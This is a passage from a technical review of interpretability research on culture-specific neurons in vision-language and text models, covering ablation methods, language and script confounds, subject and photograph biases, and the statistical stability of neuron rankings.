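For Bulgaria and Ethiopia, the model did 10 to 12 points worse on the evaluation half than on the identification half. Part of this is probably bad luck on questions where two options were nearly tied. Any disturbance changes some of those answers, which tends to bring accuracy back up. Brazil and China start near 70%, so an answer that changes is more likely to have been right before. If this explanation is correct, random masks should also raise accuracy for Bulgaria and lower it for China. Either way, these differences between cultures cancel out in the average self–cross gap.

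### Zero is not a neutral value

Setting a gate to zero does more than remove information about the input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies how specific the components behind a language model's behavior are, points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since nothing in training makes it a component's default. The paper therefore repeats its main experiments with mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of inputs.

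*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an activation with its average deletes only the information that varies between inputs. Setting it to zero also deletes the information that is constant, and can put the model in a state it never encountered in training.

The toy neurons from the comparison of scores show what this means for cultures. If each has an average gate value of 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, the two methods shift its average gate value by these amounts:

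| Neuron | Zero: culture A | Zero: other cultures | Mean: culture A | Mean: other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1, almost always on | −0.92 | −0.91 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| N3, clearly prefers A | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.23 | +0.08 |
| N5, quiet for A | −0.10 | −0.50 | +0.30 | −0.10 |

Zeroing N1 causes a large shift for every culture, although the neuron barely distinguishes between them. Some answers may therefore change under LAP's masks because later layers lose a constant they rely on, rather than because the model loses knowledge. Mean ablation would leave that constant in place. For N3, it would also disturb the other cultures much less, relative to how much it disturbs A. It would also test neurons like N5 for A, which zeroing can't do.

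It still wouldn't remove a neuron's contribution entirely, because the block multiplies the gate by *v*, which varies from token to token. To hold the contribution fixed, researchers would have to replace the product of the gate and *v* with a constant.

Resample ablation, a more elaborate method, replaces an activation with its value on a different input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls it probably the most principled option, because every replacement is a value that the network produces. For the tilgul question, researchers could replace the India neurons' gate values with the values the same neurons take on a Norwegian question. In a vision-language model, they would first have to decide which tokens to match, since the two photographs may differ in size and content.

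The same study found that when researchers remove one attention layer of a language model, another often compensates. A mask with a small effect may therefore contain neurons that the model normally uses but can do without. This could partly explain why cultural knowledge in LLaVA looks diffuse.

Zeroing doesn't necessarily exaggerate the damage. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports removing units from image-recognition networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Setting the units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their average. Zhao and colleagues tried only zeroing, so another method could change their results in either direction. The self–cross gap is less sensitive to the choice of method than the self-effect, because both parts of the gap come from the same intervention.

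### Ranking neurons by their effect on the answer

An alternative is to rank neurons by what they contribute to the answer instead of how often they fire. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, do this for vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They look for neurons that matter for a task, such as answering questions about images or reading text in them. Their method, HONES, has three steps:

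1. Find the attention heads that matter most. A head is one of several parallel units in an attention layer. For each head, the researchers replace its output with the average of the other heads in the layer and measure how much performance drops. They keep the top 25 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the top 30 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.
2. Calculate how much each neuron supports the right answer. They multiply the neuron's activation at the last input token by its row of output weights, then measure how far the result points toward the vector that the model uses to score the answer's words.
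3. Disrupt each important head in turn and repeat the second step. A neuron's score is the average drop in its support for the right answer, with more weight on the more important heads.

The researchers ranked neurons on 7,000 images and tested the masks on 3,000 others. Each mask contained 1% of the neurons, the same share as in the culture study. These are the relative drops in question-answering accuracy:

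| How the neurons were ranked | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Entropy of activation probability | 3.2% | −2.4% (improves) |
| Activation probability | 11.3% | 5.0% |
| Mean activation | 6.8% | 22.1% |
| QRNCA, a gradient-based attribution method | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| HONES without attention heads | 10.2% | 11.0% |
| HONES | 27.3% | 36.5% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers 67.5% of these questions correctly without a mask, so a relative drop of 36.5% is about 25 points. As with cultures, masking the neurons selected by the entropy score barely lowers accuracy or slightly raises it. Mean activation works well in one model and poorly in the other. Wang and colleagues conclude that a neuron's activity is often a poor indicator of how much it matters.

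This suggests that the masks in the culture study contain many neurons that contribute nothing to the answers. If so, a much smaller mask chosen by attribution might lower accuracy on Indian questions just as much. But the drop of 25 points is not comparable to CAS's 5.5, because HONES selects neurons that matter for answering questions in general. Removing those would presumably lower accuracy for every culture, giving a large self-effect and an equally large cross-effect. Wang and colleagues found that neurons shared between tasks usually mattered more than neurons specific to one task. If the same is true of cultures, the neurons a model needs most for Indian questions will mostly not be specific to India.

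Attribution can still help find culture-specific neurons if it includes a comparison between cultures. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* does this for text models, keeping a neuron for a country only if the neuron's score for that country is at least half a standard deviation above its average over 16 countries. On two cultural knowledge benchmarks, removing the selected neurons from Gemma-3-12B reduced performance most for the target culture.

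For images, HONES would need a further change because it scores neurons only at the last input token. A neuron that helps recognize tilgul probably acts on the image tokens, long before the model chooses between Makar Sankrant and the other festivals. Attention then carries the result to the last token. HONES could score the neurons that use the result there highly, but would miss the one that helped recognize the sweet. The firing-based scores have the opposite bias, since most of the tokens they count come from the image.

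## Culture told apart from language, country names and subject matter

Switching off a culture's neurons hurts answers about that culture most, but its questions may differ from the rest in more than culture. A score reflects any difference between two sets of questions, including their language, the country names in them, the mix of subjects, and the size and style of the photographs. Testing the masks on the evaluation half, as Zhao and colleagues do, doesn't solve this, because if an unusual number of the questions about India are about food, that is probably true of both halves.

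Researchers have tested more of these explanations in text models than in vision-language models. The most thorough work is *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, which introduces a method called CULNIG. The two studies have these controls:

| Possible difference | Zhao and colleagues | CULNIG |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the questions | English only | English, plus one test in 13 languages |
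| Country names in the text | None | Removes neurons that help pass on a country name |
| Skill at multiple-choice questions | Tests each mask on other cultures | Subtracts the score for the same options without the question |
| Mix of subjects | None | Finds neurons on three subjects, tests them on three others |
| Properties of the photographs | None | Not needed (text only) |
| Overlap with related cultures | CAS subtracts the runner-up | Compares each country with the neuron's average |

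### The language of the questions

Zhao and colleagues used only English text, so the questions can't make a neuron that detects written Marathi rank highly for India. But some local language remains. The options in the tilgul question are Indian festival names in Latin letters, and photographs can show shop signs and packaging in the local script.

English questions also have a cost, since models sometimes know more about a culture in its own language. Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, took question templates from BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge, and filled them in for different countries and languages. One template asks at what age children start preschool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had these scores on the full sets of questions:

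| Language of the question | About the United States | About China |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 70 |
| Chinese | 82 | 76 |

Averaged over eight models, scores on Chinese culture were 8.8 points higher in Chinese than in English, and scores on Indonesian culture were 15.7 points higher in Indonesian than in English. Scores on Iranian culture were 0.95 points lower in Persian than in English, which Ying and colleagues attribute to models trained on little or no Persian.

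They also recorded the most active neurons in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as the models answered, and calculated what share of the neurons active for a question asked in Chinese were not active for the same question in English. This share was higher in both models for questions about China than for questions about the United States. The results for other languages mostly followed the same pattern as the scores. In Llama-3-8B, for example, the share was higher for Indonesian culture but lower for Sundanese culture, where asking in the local language didn't help. Spanish was an exception. If a model uses partly different neurons when asked about China in Chinese, a search with English questions will miss some of them.

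Prompting in the local language may help less in vision-language models. *See It from My Perspective* (2024) reports that prompting such models in Chinese did not consistently reduce their Western bias. Prompting in a language closer to the target culture helped much more if that language was common in the underlying language model's training data. Questions in the local language are therefore more likely to change the results for China than for Breton-speaking France.

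Zhao and colleagues leave open whether they would find the same neurons with questions in other languages. Researchers could repeat the search with CVQA's local-language questions and compare the masks.

### Subtracting the language neurons

Another approach is to keep the local language and remove the language neurons afterward. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried this with four text models. They compiled MUREL, a collection of 69 datasets with 85.2 million tokens about six cultures, each represented by one language: English, German, Danish, Russian, Persian or Chinese. It contains idioms, poems, social norms and survey statements such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("Family is important in my life"). The method has three steps:

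1. Run 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through the model and select the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores. These are the language neurons.
2. Run 10 million tokens of MUREL text per culture through the model and calculate the same entropy across cultures, now called CAPE (culture activation probability entropy). The 1% with the lowest scores are the culture neurons.
3. Remove the language neurons from each culture's set. The remaining neurons are "pure" culture neurons.

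On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons were pure. Namazifard and Galke set neurons to zero and measured perplexity on other MUREL text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so higher values mean worse predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pure neurons accounted for about 76.3% of the perplexity increase caused by zeroing all culture neurons. The effect on text from other cultures was small, and zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. In the first version of the study, Namazifard and Galke concluded that researchers can modulate culture neurons independently of language neurons. In the published version, they softened this to "largely independently".

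This design is weak because culture and language always go together in MUREL. All the text about Danish culture is in Danish, so a neuron that detects Danish will look like a Danish culture neuron unless the first step identifies it. That step uses only Wikipedia, which contains little dialogue, slang or verse. A neuron that responds to conversational Danish could therefore be mistaken for a culture neuron, as could one that narrowly missed the cut-off for language neurons. Separating culture from language would require data on different cultures that share a language, or on one culture in several languages.

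A further problem with the Qwen2.5-7B results is that Namazifard and Galke probably searched less than a fifth of the model's neurons. They give the total as 100,352, which is 28 layers times 3,584, the length of a token's vector. But the model's feed-forward blocks contain 530,432 neurons, as in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The 1,004 neurons they selected are 1% of the smaller figure.

### Language neurons mostly follow the script

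It is also unclear whether the neurons that LAPE selects represent a language or only its script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by converting sentences into Latin letters and applying LAPE separately to the original and romanized text, using both neurons and sparse autoencoder features. If the units selected for Hindi represented the language itself, LAPE should have selected mostly the same units for both versions.

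Overlap is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so it ranges from 0 (no units in common) to 1 (identical sets). In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between original and romanized text was typically below 0.3. The overlap between romanized text and English was close to zero, so the model doesn't treat romanized Hindi as English either. Even removing the accent marks from romanized Hindi led to a largely different set.

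Shuffling the words within each sentence made much less difference. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap with the original text was often above 0.7. Larger models had the same division between scripts even though they could translate romanized text fairly well, so a failure to understand it doesn't explain the result.

Russian, Persian and Chinese each have a script that no other language in MUREL uses, so CAPE's entropy score can't distinguish a neuron that detects Cyrillic letters from one that encodes knowledge about Russia. CAPE can separate the two only if the Wikipedia step removes the neurons that detect scripts.

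Verma and colleagues studied only text models, but vision-language models may have neurons that respond to scripts in photographs. A shop sign in Sinhala is strong evidence that a photograph is from Sri Lanka, and a neuron that detects Sinhala letters could score well for Sri Lanka even though all the questions are in English. Researchers could test this by blurring the writing in the photographs and recording the neurons' activations again.

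### A failed attempt to reproduce CAPE

The researchers who developed CULNIG repeated the CAPE experiment on Gemma-3-12B, one of the four models in the original study. They found these numbers of neurons:

| Culture | Language neurons | Culture neurons | Pure culture neurons | Pure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 914 | 412 | 60 | 15% |
| German | 1,087 | 477 | 80 | 17% |
| Russian | 1,157 | 810 | 221 | 27% |
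| Persian | 1,115 | 718 | 264 | 37% |
| English | 773 | 1,059 | 644 | 61% |
| Chinese | 2,440 | 3,897 | 2,462 | 63% |

Across all six cultures, 51% of the culture neurons are pure, close to the original average of 56.7%. But more than half of the culture neurons are for Chinese culture. For Danish and German, over four fifths of the culture neurons are also language neurons.

Zeroing the language neurons or the full set of culture neurons raised perplexity most on text from the matching culture, but zeroing the pure neurons had little effect on any text. The researchers suspect that most of the culture neurons are language neurons. Zeroing any of the three sets had little effect on accuracy in cultural benchmarks.

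The change in perplexity may depend on the setup. The original study used the base version of Gemma-3-12B, whereas the replication used the version trained to follow instructions. Settings such as input length may also have differed.

The benchmark results may differ from the original findings because perplexity and accuracy measure different things. Perplexity is calculated over every token, so it also reflects how well a model predicts grammar and spelling. A neuron that helps a model predict natural Danish can lower perplexity on a text about Danish norms without containing knowledge of those norms, but it may not help the model choose the right answer to a question about Denmark.

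The benchmark questions were also all in English, the language in which the three sets of neurons had the least effect on perplexity. The lack of an effect on accuracy would be expected if these are language neurons, but also if they store cultural knowledge that the model uses only when it reads the local language, which the results of Ying and colleagues suggest is possible. Asking the questions in the local languages would help distinguish these explanations. BLEnD includes such questions, and the researchers used them to test CULNIG's neurons but tested CAPE's only in English.

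Finally, CAPE selects neurons by how often they fire, while CULNIG selects them by their estimated effect on the answer. CAPE's neurons are mostly in the upper layers, and CULNIG's mostly in the early to middle layers. Other research suggests that multilingual models convert text into a shared representation in early layers, process its meaning in middle layers, and convert the result back into a particular language in upper layers. The researchers therefore hypothesize that CAPE's neurons mainly respond to token patterns typical of a culture's texts.

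### Country names and multiple-choice skill

Every BLEnD question names a country. One asks about a common snack for preschool children in the UK, with the options cookie, egg, fruit and jelly. A neuron could help with this question because it stores knowledge about British snacks, because it passes on the information that the question is about the UK, or because it helps the model choose between lettered options. CULNIG tries to keep only the neurons that store cultural knowledge:

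1. It multiplies a neuron's activation at each token by the gradient, which is how fast the probability of the right answer rises as the activation increases. The neuron's score for the question is the highest value over all tokens.
2. It calculates the same score for a version of the prompt that has the options and the answer format but no question, and subtracts it. This removes neurons that help with multiple-choice questions in general.
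3. It removes the 1% of neurons that contribute most to a reading test about country names. In one passage, Matthew applies for internships in two countries but hears back from only one company, and the model has to name the country where he worked. This requires no cultural knowledge.
4. To find neurons for a single country, it keeps only those whose score for that country is at least half a standard deviation above their average over BLEnD's 16 countries.

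Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.03. Its score is their product, 0.06, so setting the activation to zero should lower the probability of the right answer by about 6 percentage points. This is approximate because the gradient can change as the activation falls from 2 to 0. But the researchers can score all 1.1 million neurons they consider in Gemma-3-12B in a single run per question, whereas switching them off one at a time would take 1.1 million runs. A negative activation with a negative gradient also gives a positive score, so the method can find useful neurons that counts of positive gate values miss.

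Without the fourth step, CULNIG finds culture-general neurons, which support cultural knowledge across countries. These are the neurons whose removal cut Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on BLEnD from 64.2% to 37.9%, compared with 63.6% for random neurons. Masking the same 8,087 neurons did much less damage on general language tests:

| Test | All neurons on | Culture-general neurons off | Random neurons off |
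|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 79.7% | 75.1% | 79.2% |
| QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question) | 75.4% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) | 78.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |

When the researchers averaged the score over all tokens instead of taking the highest value, masking a similar number of neurons lowered BLEnD accuracy only to 59.5%. This supports the objection that averaging hides brief cultural signals.

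Without the second control step, the method selected fewer neurons, but masking them lowered accuracy to 70.1% on CommonsenseQA and 67.5% on QNLI, while the effect on BLEnD was almost the same as with the step. Even with all the controls, the selected neurons are not purely cultural in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking them reduced CommonsenseQA accuracy from 76.7% to 52.0%, while masking random neurons reduced it only to 72.8%.

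The country-name filter made a large difference in two of the six models. Without it, masking the selected neurons reduced accuracy on the reading test from 100% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B and to 0.1% in phi-4. With the filter, accuracy was 96% and 100%, respectively. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the unfiltered masks probably did more than impair the models' ability to identify the country, and may have prevented them from giving usable answers. In the other four models, accuracy stayed above 98% even without the filter.

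Zhao and colleagues have no comparable filter. Country names in the text are probably a smaller problem for their scores, because a name takes up only one or two tokens and can't affect the image tokens before it. Visual clues to the country can take up many more tokens.

Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* that adding another country's flag to a picture sharply reduced models' accuracy at recognizing a cultural item. The models' attention shifted toward the flag. If flags, license plates or banknotes appear often enough in a country's photographs, neurons that detect them could enter that country's mask.

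Such neurons would not necessarily help the model answer questions like the one about tilgul, where all four options are Indian festivals. Country recognition alone is a weaker explanation for why masks reduce accuracy if more of CVQA's wrong options come from the same culture as the right one.

### Particular facts or a general signal

A culture-specific neuron could signal that the subject is Iran whenever it comes up, or it could contribute to a few facts about Iran. To examine this, the CULNIG researchers plotted individual neurons' scores in Gemma-3-12B on each question to which the model gave the right answer with a probability above 50%. The top Iran-specific neuron had a positive score on only 38% of the questions about Iran, and the top culture-general neuron on 29% of all questions. The culture-general neuron's high scores were spread across countries and subjects.

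They conclude that the neurons encode particular pieces of knowledge. The 38% is especially low because one token with a positive contribution would be enough. However, the score measures a neuron's effect on the answer, and a neuron could be active on every question about Iran without affecting many of the answers, for example because all the options are equally Iranian. The result is therefore better evidence against a signal that the model always needs than against one that is always present.

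Zou, Jiao and Hu, in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that individual neurons often mix cultural knowledge with surface details of the wording. They use sparse autoencoder features instead, and report that some stay selective for a culture when the wording or type of task changes.

Scores based on firing favor neurons that respond to the general look of a country, so the masks in the vision-language study may contain more general signals than CULNIG's masks do. Plotting the effects of single neurons across CVQA questions would check this directly, but nobody has done it.

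### Subjects and photographs

An uneven mix of subjects can make a neuron look culture-specific. Suppose a neuron fires on 30% of the tokens in questions about food and 5% of those in other questions. If half of one country's questions are about food, the neuron's firing probability for that country is 17.5%. If food makes up 15% of the questions for every other country, its firing probability for each of them is 8.75%. CAS would give the neuron a score of 0.0875 for the first country, although it responds only to food. That lead is large compared with the typical deviation from a neuron's average in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is about 2 percentage points.

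Switching neurons off might not reveal the mistake. If a mask of food neurons lowered accuracy on food questions by 10 points and had no other effect, accuracy would fall by 5 points for the first country and 1.5 points for the others. The self–cross gap would be −3.5 points, close to the average of −3.61 that Zhao and colleagues found for CAS in Pangea-7B.

Broad subjects are unlikely to explain the whole effect, though. CVQA has ten subject categories but 25 culture groups, so several groups must lean toward the same categories. Masking food neurons would then also harm answers for other groups with many food questions. This explanation is less plausible because, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CAS's masks change no more answers about other cultures than a random mask does. Narrower subjects are harder to rule out. If only the Norwegian questions contain much skiing, masking a skiing neuron looks the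 same as masking a Norway neuron, and it is debatable whether the skiing neuron should count as a Norway neuron.

BLEnD reduces this problem because it adapts the same question templates to every country. CULNIG identifies neurons using questions about food, work and sport, then tests them on questions about education, family and holidays. A neuron that responds only to food would have little effect on the second set. With CVQA, researchers could calculate a neuron's firing probability separately for each subject and average the results. That would give each subject equal weight in every culture, but the smallest groups have only about 100 identification questions, or about ten per subject.

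The photographs may be the hardest problem. So few people contributed to each country–language pair that one person's phone, favorite neighborhood or habit of photographing food from above can affect a large part of a group. These features need not appear in any other group, so the argument about broad subjects doesn't apply to them. Zhao and colleagues report no control for image size, lighting or style. A useful test would identify neurons using one contributor's photographs and switch them off while the model processes another's.

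Recognizing a country can also be much easier than identifying items from its culture. *IndiaCultureVL-Bench* tested four small vision-language models on 100 synthetic images of Indian food, instruments, dances and other cultural items. The models' average accuracy in naming the country ranged from 84% to 99.9%, but they often failed to name the item, such as a veena (a string instrument) or a lassi (a yogurt drink). Generated images may look more stereotypically Indian than real photographs, but a model can still have a strong signal for India without being able to identify the item shown. A score based on firing would find the neurons behind that signal.

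### Where one culture ends and the next begins

Closely related cultures are a stricter test because they share more of the features that could distort a score. Zhao and colleagues ran two such tests with CAS on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They don't specify which cultures they compared each subgroup with. This matters because CAS depends on the runner-up culture.

In the first test, Zhao and colleagues selected neurons separately for each of the six Indian language groups. Switching off each group's neurons changed accuracy on that group's questions by between −3.0 and +4.0 points. Hindi lost 2.0 points, which they interpret as a sign of relatively strong Hindi-specific neurons, but this is a net loss of two correct answers out of 101. Marathi's gain of 4.0 points is a net gain of four correct answers, and so is Tamil's gain of 3.7 points when they switched off the Urdu neurons. With about 100 questions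 per group and a flip rate of 8%, the standard error is up to 2.8 points, so the accuracy results show no clear effect for any group.

The second test compared seven Spanish-speaking countries. The effects were larger here. Accuracy fell by 6.8 points for Mexico (11 of 162 answers) and 5.1 points for Chile (6 of 117). If the share of answers that switched between right and wrong was no higher for Mexico than Chile's 12%, Mexico's drop is about 2.5 standard errors from zero. This suggests a real effect, but the evidence is weaker because Mexico's drop was the largest of seven, and a drop this large is more likely to occur by chance among seven countries than in a single one.

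The flip rates for other subgroups are more informative:

| Subgroups | Flips on own questions | Flips on the other subgroups' questions |
|---|---|---|
| India, six languages | up to 8.0% | mostly 1.5% to 6.8% |
| Spanish, seven countries | up to 12.0% | often 7.5% to 12% |

A random mask changes 4.66% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers, so the masks for Spanish-speaking countries often change about twice as many answers about one another's countries as a random mask would, while the Indian masks mostly don't have this effect on one another's subgroups. The model therefore seems to share neurons more between countries with a common language than between language groups within one country, even though all the questions are in English. Spanish names in the options, Spanish signs in the photographs and similar buildings could contribute to this. The Indian masks also change fewer answers about their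 own subgroups, so they may simply be weaker.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest that the Spanish-speaking countries share language-linked features. In both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pangea-7B, the neurons for the pooled Spanish group are unusually concentrated in the earliest layers.

CULNIG's neurons show a similar overlap between some related cultures. For each mask, the researchers ranked the 16 cultures in BLEnD by how much their accuracy fell, with 1 for the largest drop, and averaged the ranks over six models:

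| Neurons switched off | Rank of own culture | Next most affected cultures |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.0 | Spain (3.7), Azerbaijan (5.7) |
| South Korea | 1.0 | China (4.3), Indonesia (5.3) |
| Indonesia | 1.2 | West Java (2.0), Nigeria (7.0) |
| Mexico | 1.2 | Spain (3.8), Indonesia (4.0) |
| UK | 1.2 | Spain (3.2), United States (5.2) |
| Spain | 2.0 | UK (3.2), Mexico (4.3) |
| Iran | 3.5 | Indonesia (4.0), Azerbaijan (4.8) |

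The researchers cite the effect of the Mexico neurons on Spain as evidence that related cultures share neurons. But the China neurons affect Spain just as much, so questions about Spain may just be sensitive to many masks. The effect of the Spain neurons on Mexico is more convincing, because only Mexico's own neurons affect it more. The clearest case is West Java, a province of Indonesia, which ranks 2.0 for the Indonesia neurons and no higher than 5.3 for any others.

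Some of this overlap comes from CULNIG's lenient comparison between countries. If a neuron contributes equally to 12 of the 16 countries and nothing to the other four, its score for each of the 12 is 0.58 standard deviations above its average. This passes the threshold of 0.5, so the neuron could count as specific to all 12. CAS would give the same pattern a score of zero.

A vision-language model may also confuse related cultures before the decoder processes the image. *When East Asia Loses Its Names* examines how such models describe cultural artifacts from China, Japan and Korea. The models often attributed artifacts from less represented countries to a more dominant neighbor, or used a broader label such as "Asian" instead of naming a country.

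The two mistakes seem to arise in different parts of the models. The models' token probabilities suggest that naming the wrong country is tied to errors in the vision encoder or in the early combination of image and text. Giving a broader label instead is more often associated with later decoder layers.

If this is right, errors in the encoder can also distort the scores of decoder neurons. Suppose the encoder represents a Korean bowl as Japanese. A decoder neuron that responds to Japanese tableware would then fire on the Korean photograph. This would raise its firing probability for Korea and lower its CAS for Japan, so the neuron would look less specific to Japan than it is.

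## Do the rankings hold when the questions change?

Differences in subject matter or photography between countries would distort a ranking in the same direction every time. A ranking also depends on which questions happen to be in the identification half. Zhao and colleagues ranked neurons on 5,178 of CVQA's 10,374 questions. A different half would have given slightly different firing probabilities, which would have changed the order and the masks.

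### Scores, lists and effects

Researchers could rank the neurons for India twice, using two separate sets of questions. They could then compare the scores using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both rankings have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated, or compare the two lists of top-ranked neurons using the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They could also switch off the neurons on each list in turn and check whether the model's answers about India get worse by the same amount.

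In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each list has 5,304 neurons. Two random lists of that size would share about 53, a Jaccard overlap of 0.005. Two lists that share half their neurons have an overlap of 0.33.

Masking two different lists of neurons can have the same effect. If 20,000 neurons each helped a little with Indian questions, and each ranking put a random 5,304 of them at the top, the lists would share about 1,400 neurons, an overlap of only 0.15, but masking either list would do about the same damage. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, make this distinction for circuits, which are sets of connected model components that together produce a behavior. They measure structural stability by the overlap between circuits and functional stability by how well each circuit reproduces the model's answers.

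A ranking can also be stable without being specific to anything. LAP ranks neurons by how often they fire, so the always-on neuron N1 comes first for India whichever questions researchers use, but it also comes first for Norway. If firing probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2 across the decoder, an error of 0.013 in each measurement still leaves a correlation of more than 0.99 between the two rankings. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures the overlap of circuits from two halves of a dataset, but warns against treating that overlap as a measure of circuit quality. For cultures, a more useful correlation would compare how far each neuron's firing for India departs from its average, because that removes the always-on component.

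### One split, never swapped

The published version of the culture study describes the same single split as the first version. Zhao and colleagues did not swap the halves or try other splits, and they did not report the overlap between lists or any error bars.

The masks selected by CAS work on questions that weren't used in the ranking. This is good evidence that the lists contain neurons that matter for their cultures, but it doesn't show whether the other half of the questions would have produced similar lists.

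The test questions may also not be entirely new, because some may be about photographs that also appear in the other half of the data. CVQA has about two questions per photograph, and Zhao and colleagues don't say that they kept questions about the same photograph together. The sizes of the two halves suggest that they didn't. In 38 of the 39 country–language pairs, the halves differ by at most one question (the exception is Norway, with 146 and 150). Because each photograph has one to three questions, splitting by photograph would rarely produce such even halves unless the researchers had balanced them deliberately.

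If the split was random, about half of the test questions would share a photograph with a question in the identification half. Some of those identification questions would drop out because the model answered them incorrectly. Even so, a neuron that leads for Japan only because it responds to three photographs could pass the test by responding to them again.

If Zhao and colleagues instead split each list of questions in the middle, few photographs would appear in both halves. But the halves might then differ in other ways, for example if one contributor's questions came first. The study's code should show which method they used.

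### An unexplained difference between the halves

Zhao and colleagues write that the two halves "yield similar performance". This is true of most groups, but not of Sri Lanka and Pakistan in Pangea-7B:

| Model | Sri Lanka, identification | Sri Lanka, evaluation | Pakistan, identification | Pakistan, evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangea-7B | 33.9% | 61.9% | 38.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.9% | 67.3% | 73.1% | 70.4% |
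| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 38.4% | 53.1% | 57.4% | 56.5% |

With 108 to 113 questions in each half, the differences for Pangea are 4.2 and 3.7 standard errors. LLaVA has a similar difference for Indonesia, with 45.9% on one half and 35.6% on the other, a gap of 3.6 standard errors. Chance would rarely produce even one difference this large among 75 comparisons (25 groups in three models). Because some questions share a photograph, these standard errors are somewhat too small, but probably not by enough to explain all three results.

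Harder questions in one half probably don't explain Pangea's results, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B does about equally well on both halves. One of the runs or the table may contain an error. The table lists Pangea's average accuracy on the identification half as 59.4%, but only India and Romania reach that figure. The average is 49.3% when each group is weighted by its number of questions.

If the accuracies in the table are right, Pangea's rankings are based on 38 correctly answered questions for Sri Lanka and 41 for Pakistan. Swapping the halves would have given 70 and 68, so these two rankings are among the most likely to change with a different split.

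### How large a lead chance produces

CAS measures the gap between a neuron's top two cultures, so every neuron has some gap, even one that responds to all 25 cultures identically.

To see how large these gaps are, suppose that a neuron has the same true firing probability for every culture and that each measurement has a normally distributed error with standard error *s*. On average, the highest of 25 such measurements is 1.965*s* above the true value and the second-highest is 1.524*s* above it. The expected gap is

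(1.965 − 1.524) × *s* ≈ 0.44*s*

Each CAS mask contains roughly the top quarter of the neurons on which its culture leads. If all the gaps were due to chance, the smallest gap in a mask would be about 0.6*s* and the average about 1.0*s*.

The standard error depends on how much a neuron's firing varies from one photograph to the next. Zhao and colleagues don't report this. If the standard deviation between photographs is 0.10 and a culture has 60 of them,

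*s* = 0.10 / √60 ≈ 0.013

The figure of 60 is reasonable because Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered between 39 and 111 identification questions correctly for each of the 22 unpooled groups. With this value of *s*, chance alone would fill all 25 masks with neurons that lead by at least 0.8 percentage points, and by 1.3 on average.

For comparison, the standard deviation of a neuron's firing probability across the 25 cultures averages 0.0153 in this model. Random error contributes to that figure, so the real differences between cultures must be smaller. How much smaller depends heavily on the assumed variation between photographs:

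| Standard deviation between photographs | *s* with 60 photographs | Share of the variance between cultures that is error | Expected correlation between two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.006 | 18% | 0.82 |
| 0.08 | 0.010 | 46% | 0.54 |
| 0.10 | 0.013 | 71% | 0.29 |
| 0.12 | 0.015 | about 100% | about 0 |

The table is for a neuron with the average standard deviation. The last column is the expected correlation between its 25 firing probabilities in one half and those in the other. Zhao and colleagues could calculate this correlation by also recording the evaluation half, and it would show directly how much of the variation between cultures is real.

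The neurons with the largest leads should be more reliable than this average neuron. The ablation results also show that the leads are not all due to chance, unless repeated photographs explain the entire effect. A neuron with no real preference would fire equally often on new photographs from every culture, so switching it off should not produce a self–cross gap. But a mask could have its measured effect even if many of its neurons were included by chance.

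Chance affects small groups most. Assuming the same variation between photographs in both groups, *s* is 0.016 for the 39 correctly answered Japanese questions and 0.004 for the 603 in the pooled Spanish group. If a neuron had no real preference, Japan would often come first by chance, while the Spanish group almost never would. Japan's mask is therefore likely to contain more neurons that are there by chance than the masks of larger groups.

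These chance leads are also correlated across neurons. If several of the Japanese photographs happen to show snow, every neuron that responds to snow gains a lead for Japan. A list produced by chance could therefore look meaningful when researchers inspect the images that activate its neurons.

One remedy is to lower a neuron's score when the estimate of that score is uncertain. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for neurons in language models that contribute to domains such as mathematics and code. It estimates each neuron's average contribution and subtracts an amount that grows with the uncertainty of that estimate, so a neuron that contributes strongly to a few examples and little to the rest ranks lower.

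For CAS, this could mean subtracting 1.65 standard errors from every lead. With *s* at 0.013, the standard error of the difference between two cultures is 0.018, so only leads above 3 percentage points would remain positive. If no neuron had a real preference, about one in a thousand would still have a positive lead after the subtraction. The standard error would have to be calculated from the variation between photographs, not between tokens.

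### What happened with emotions

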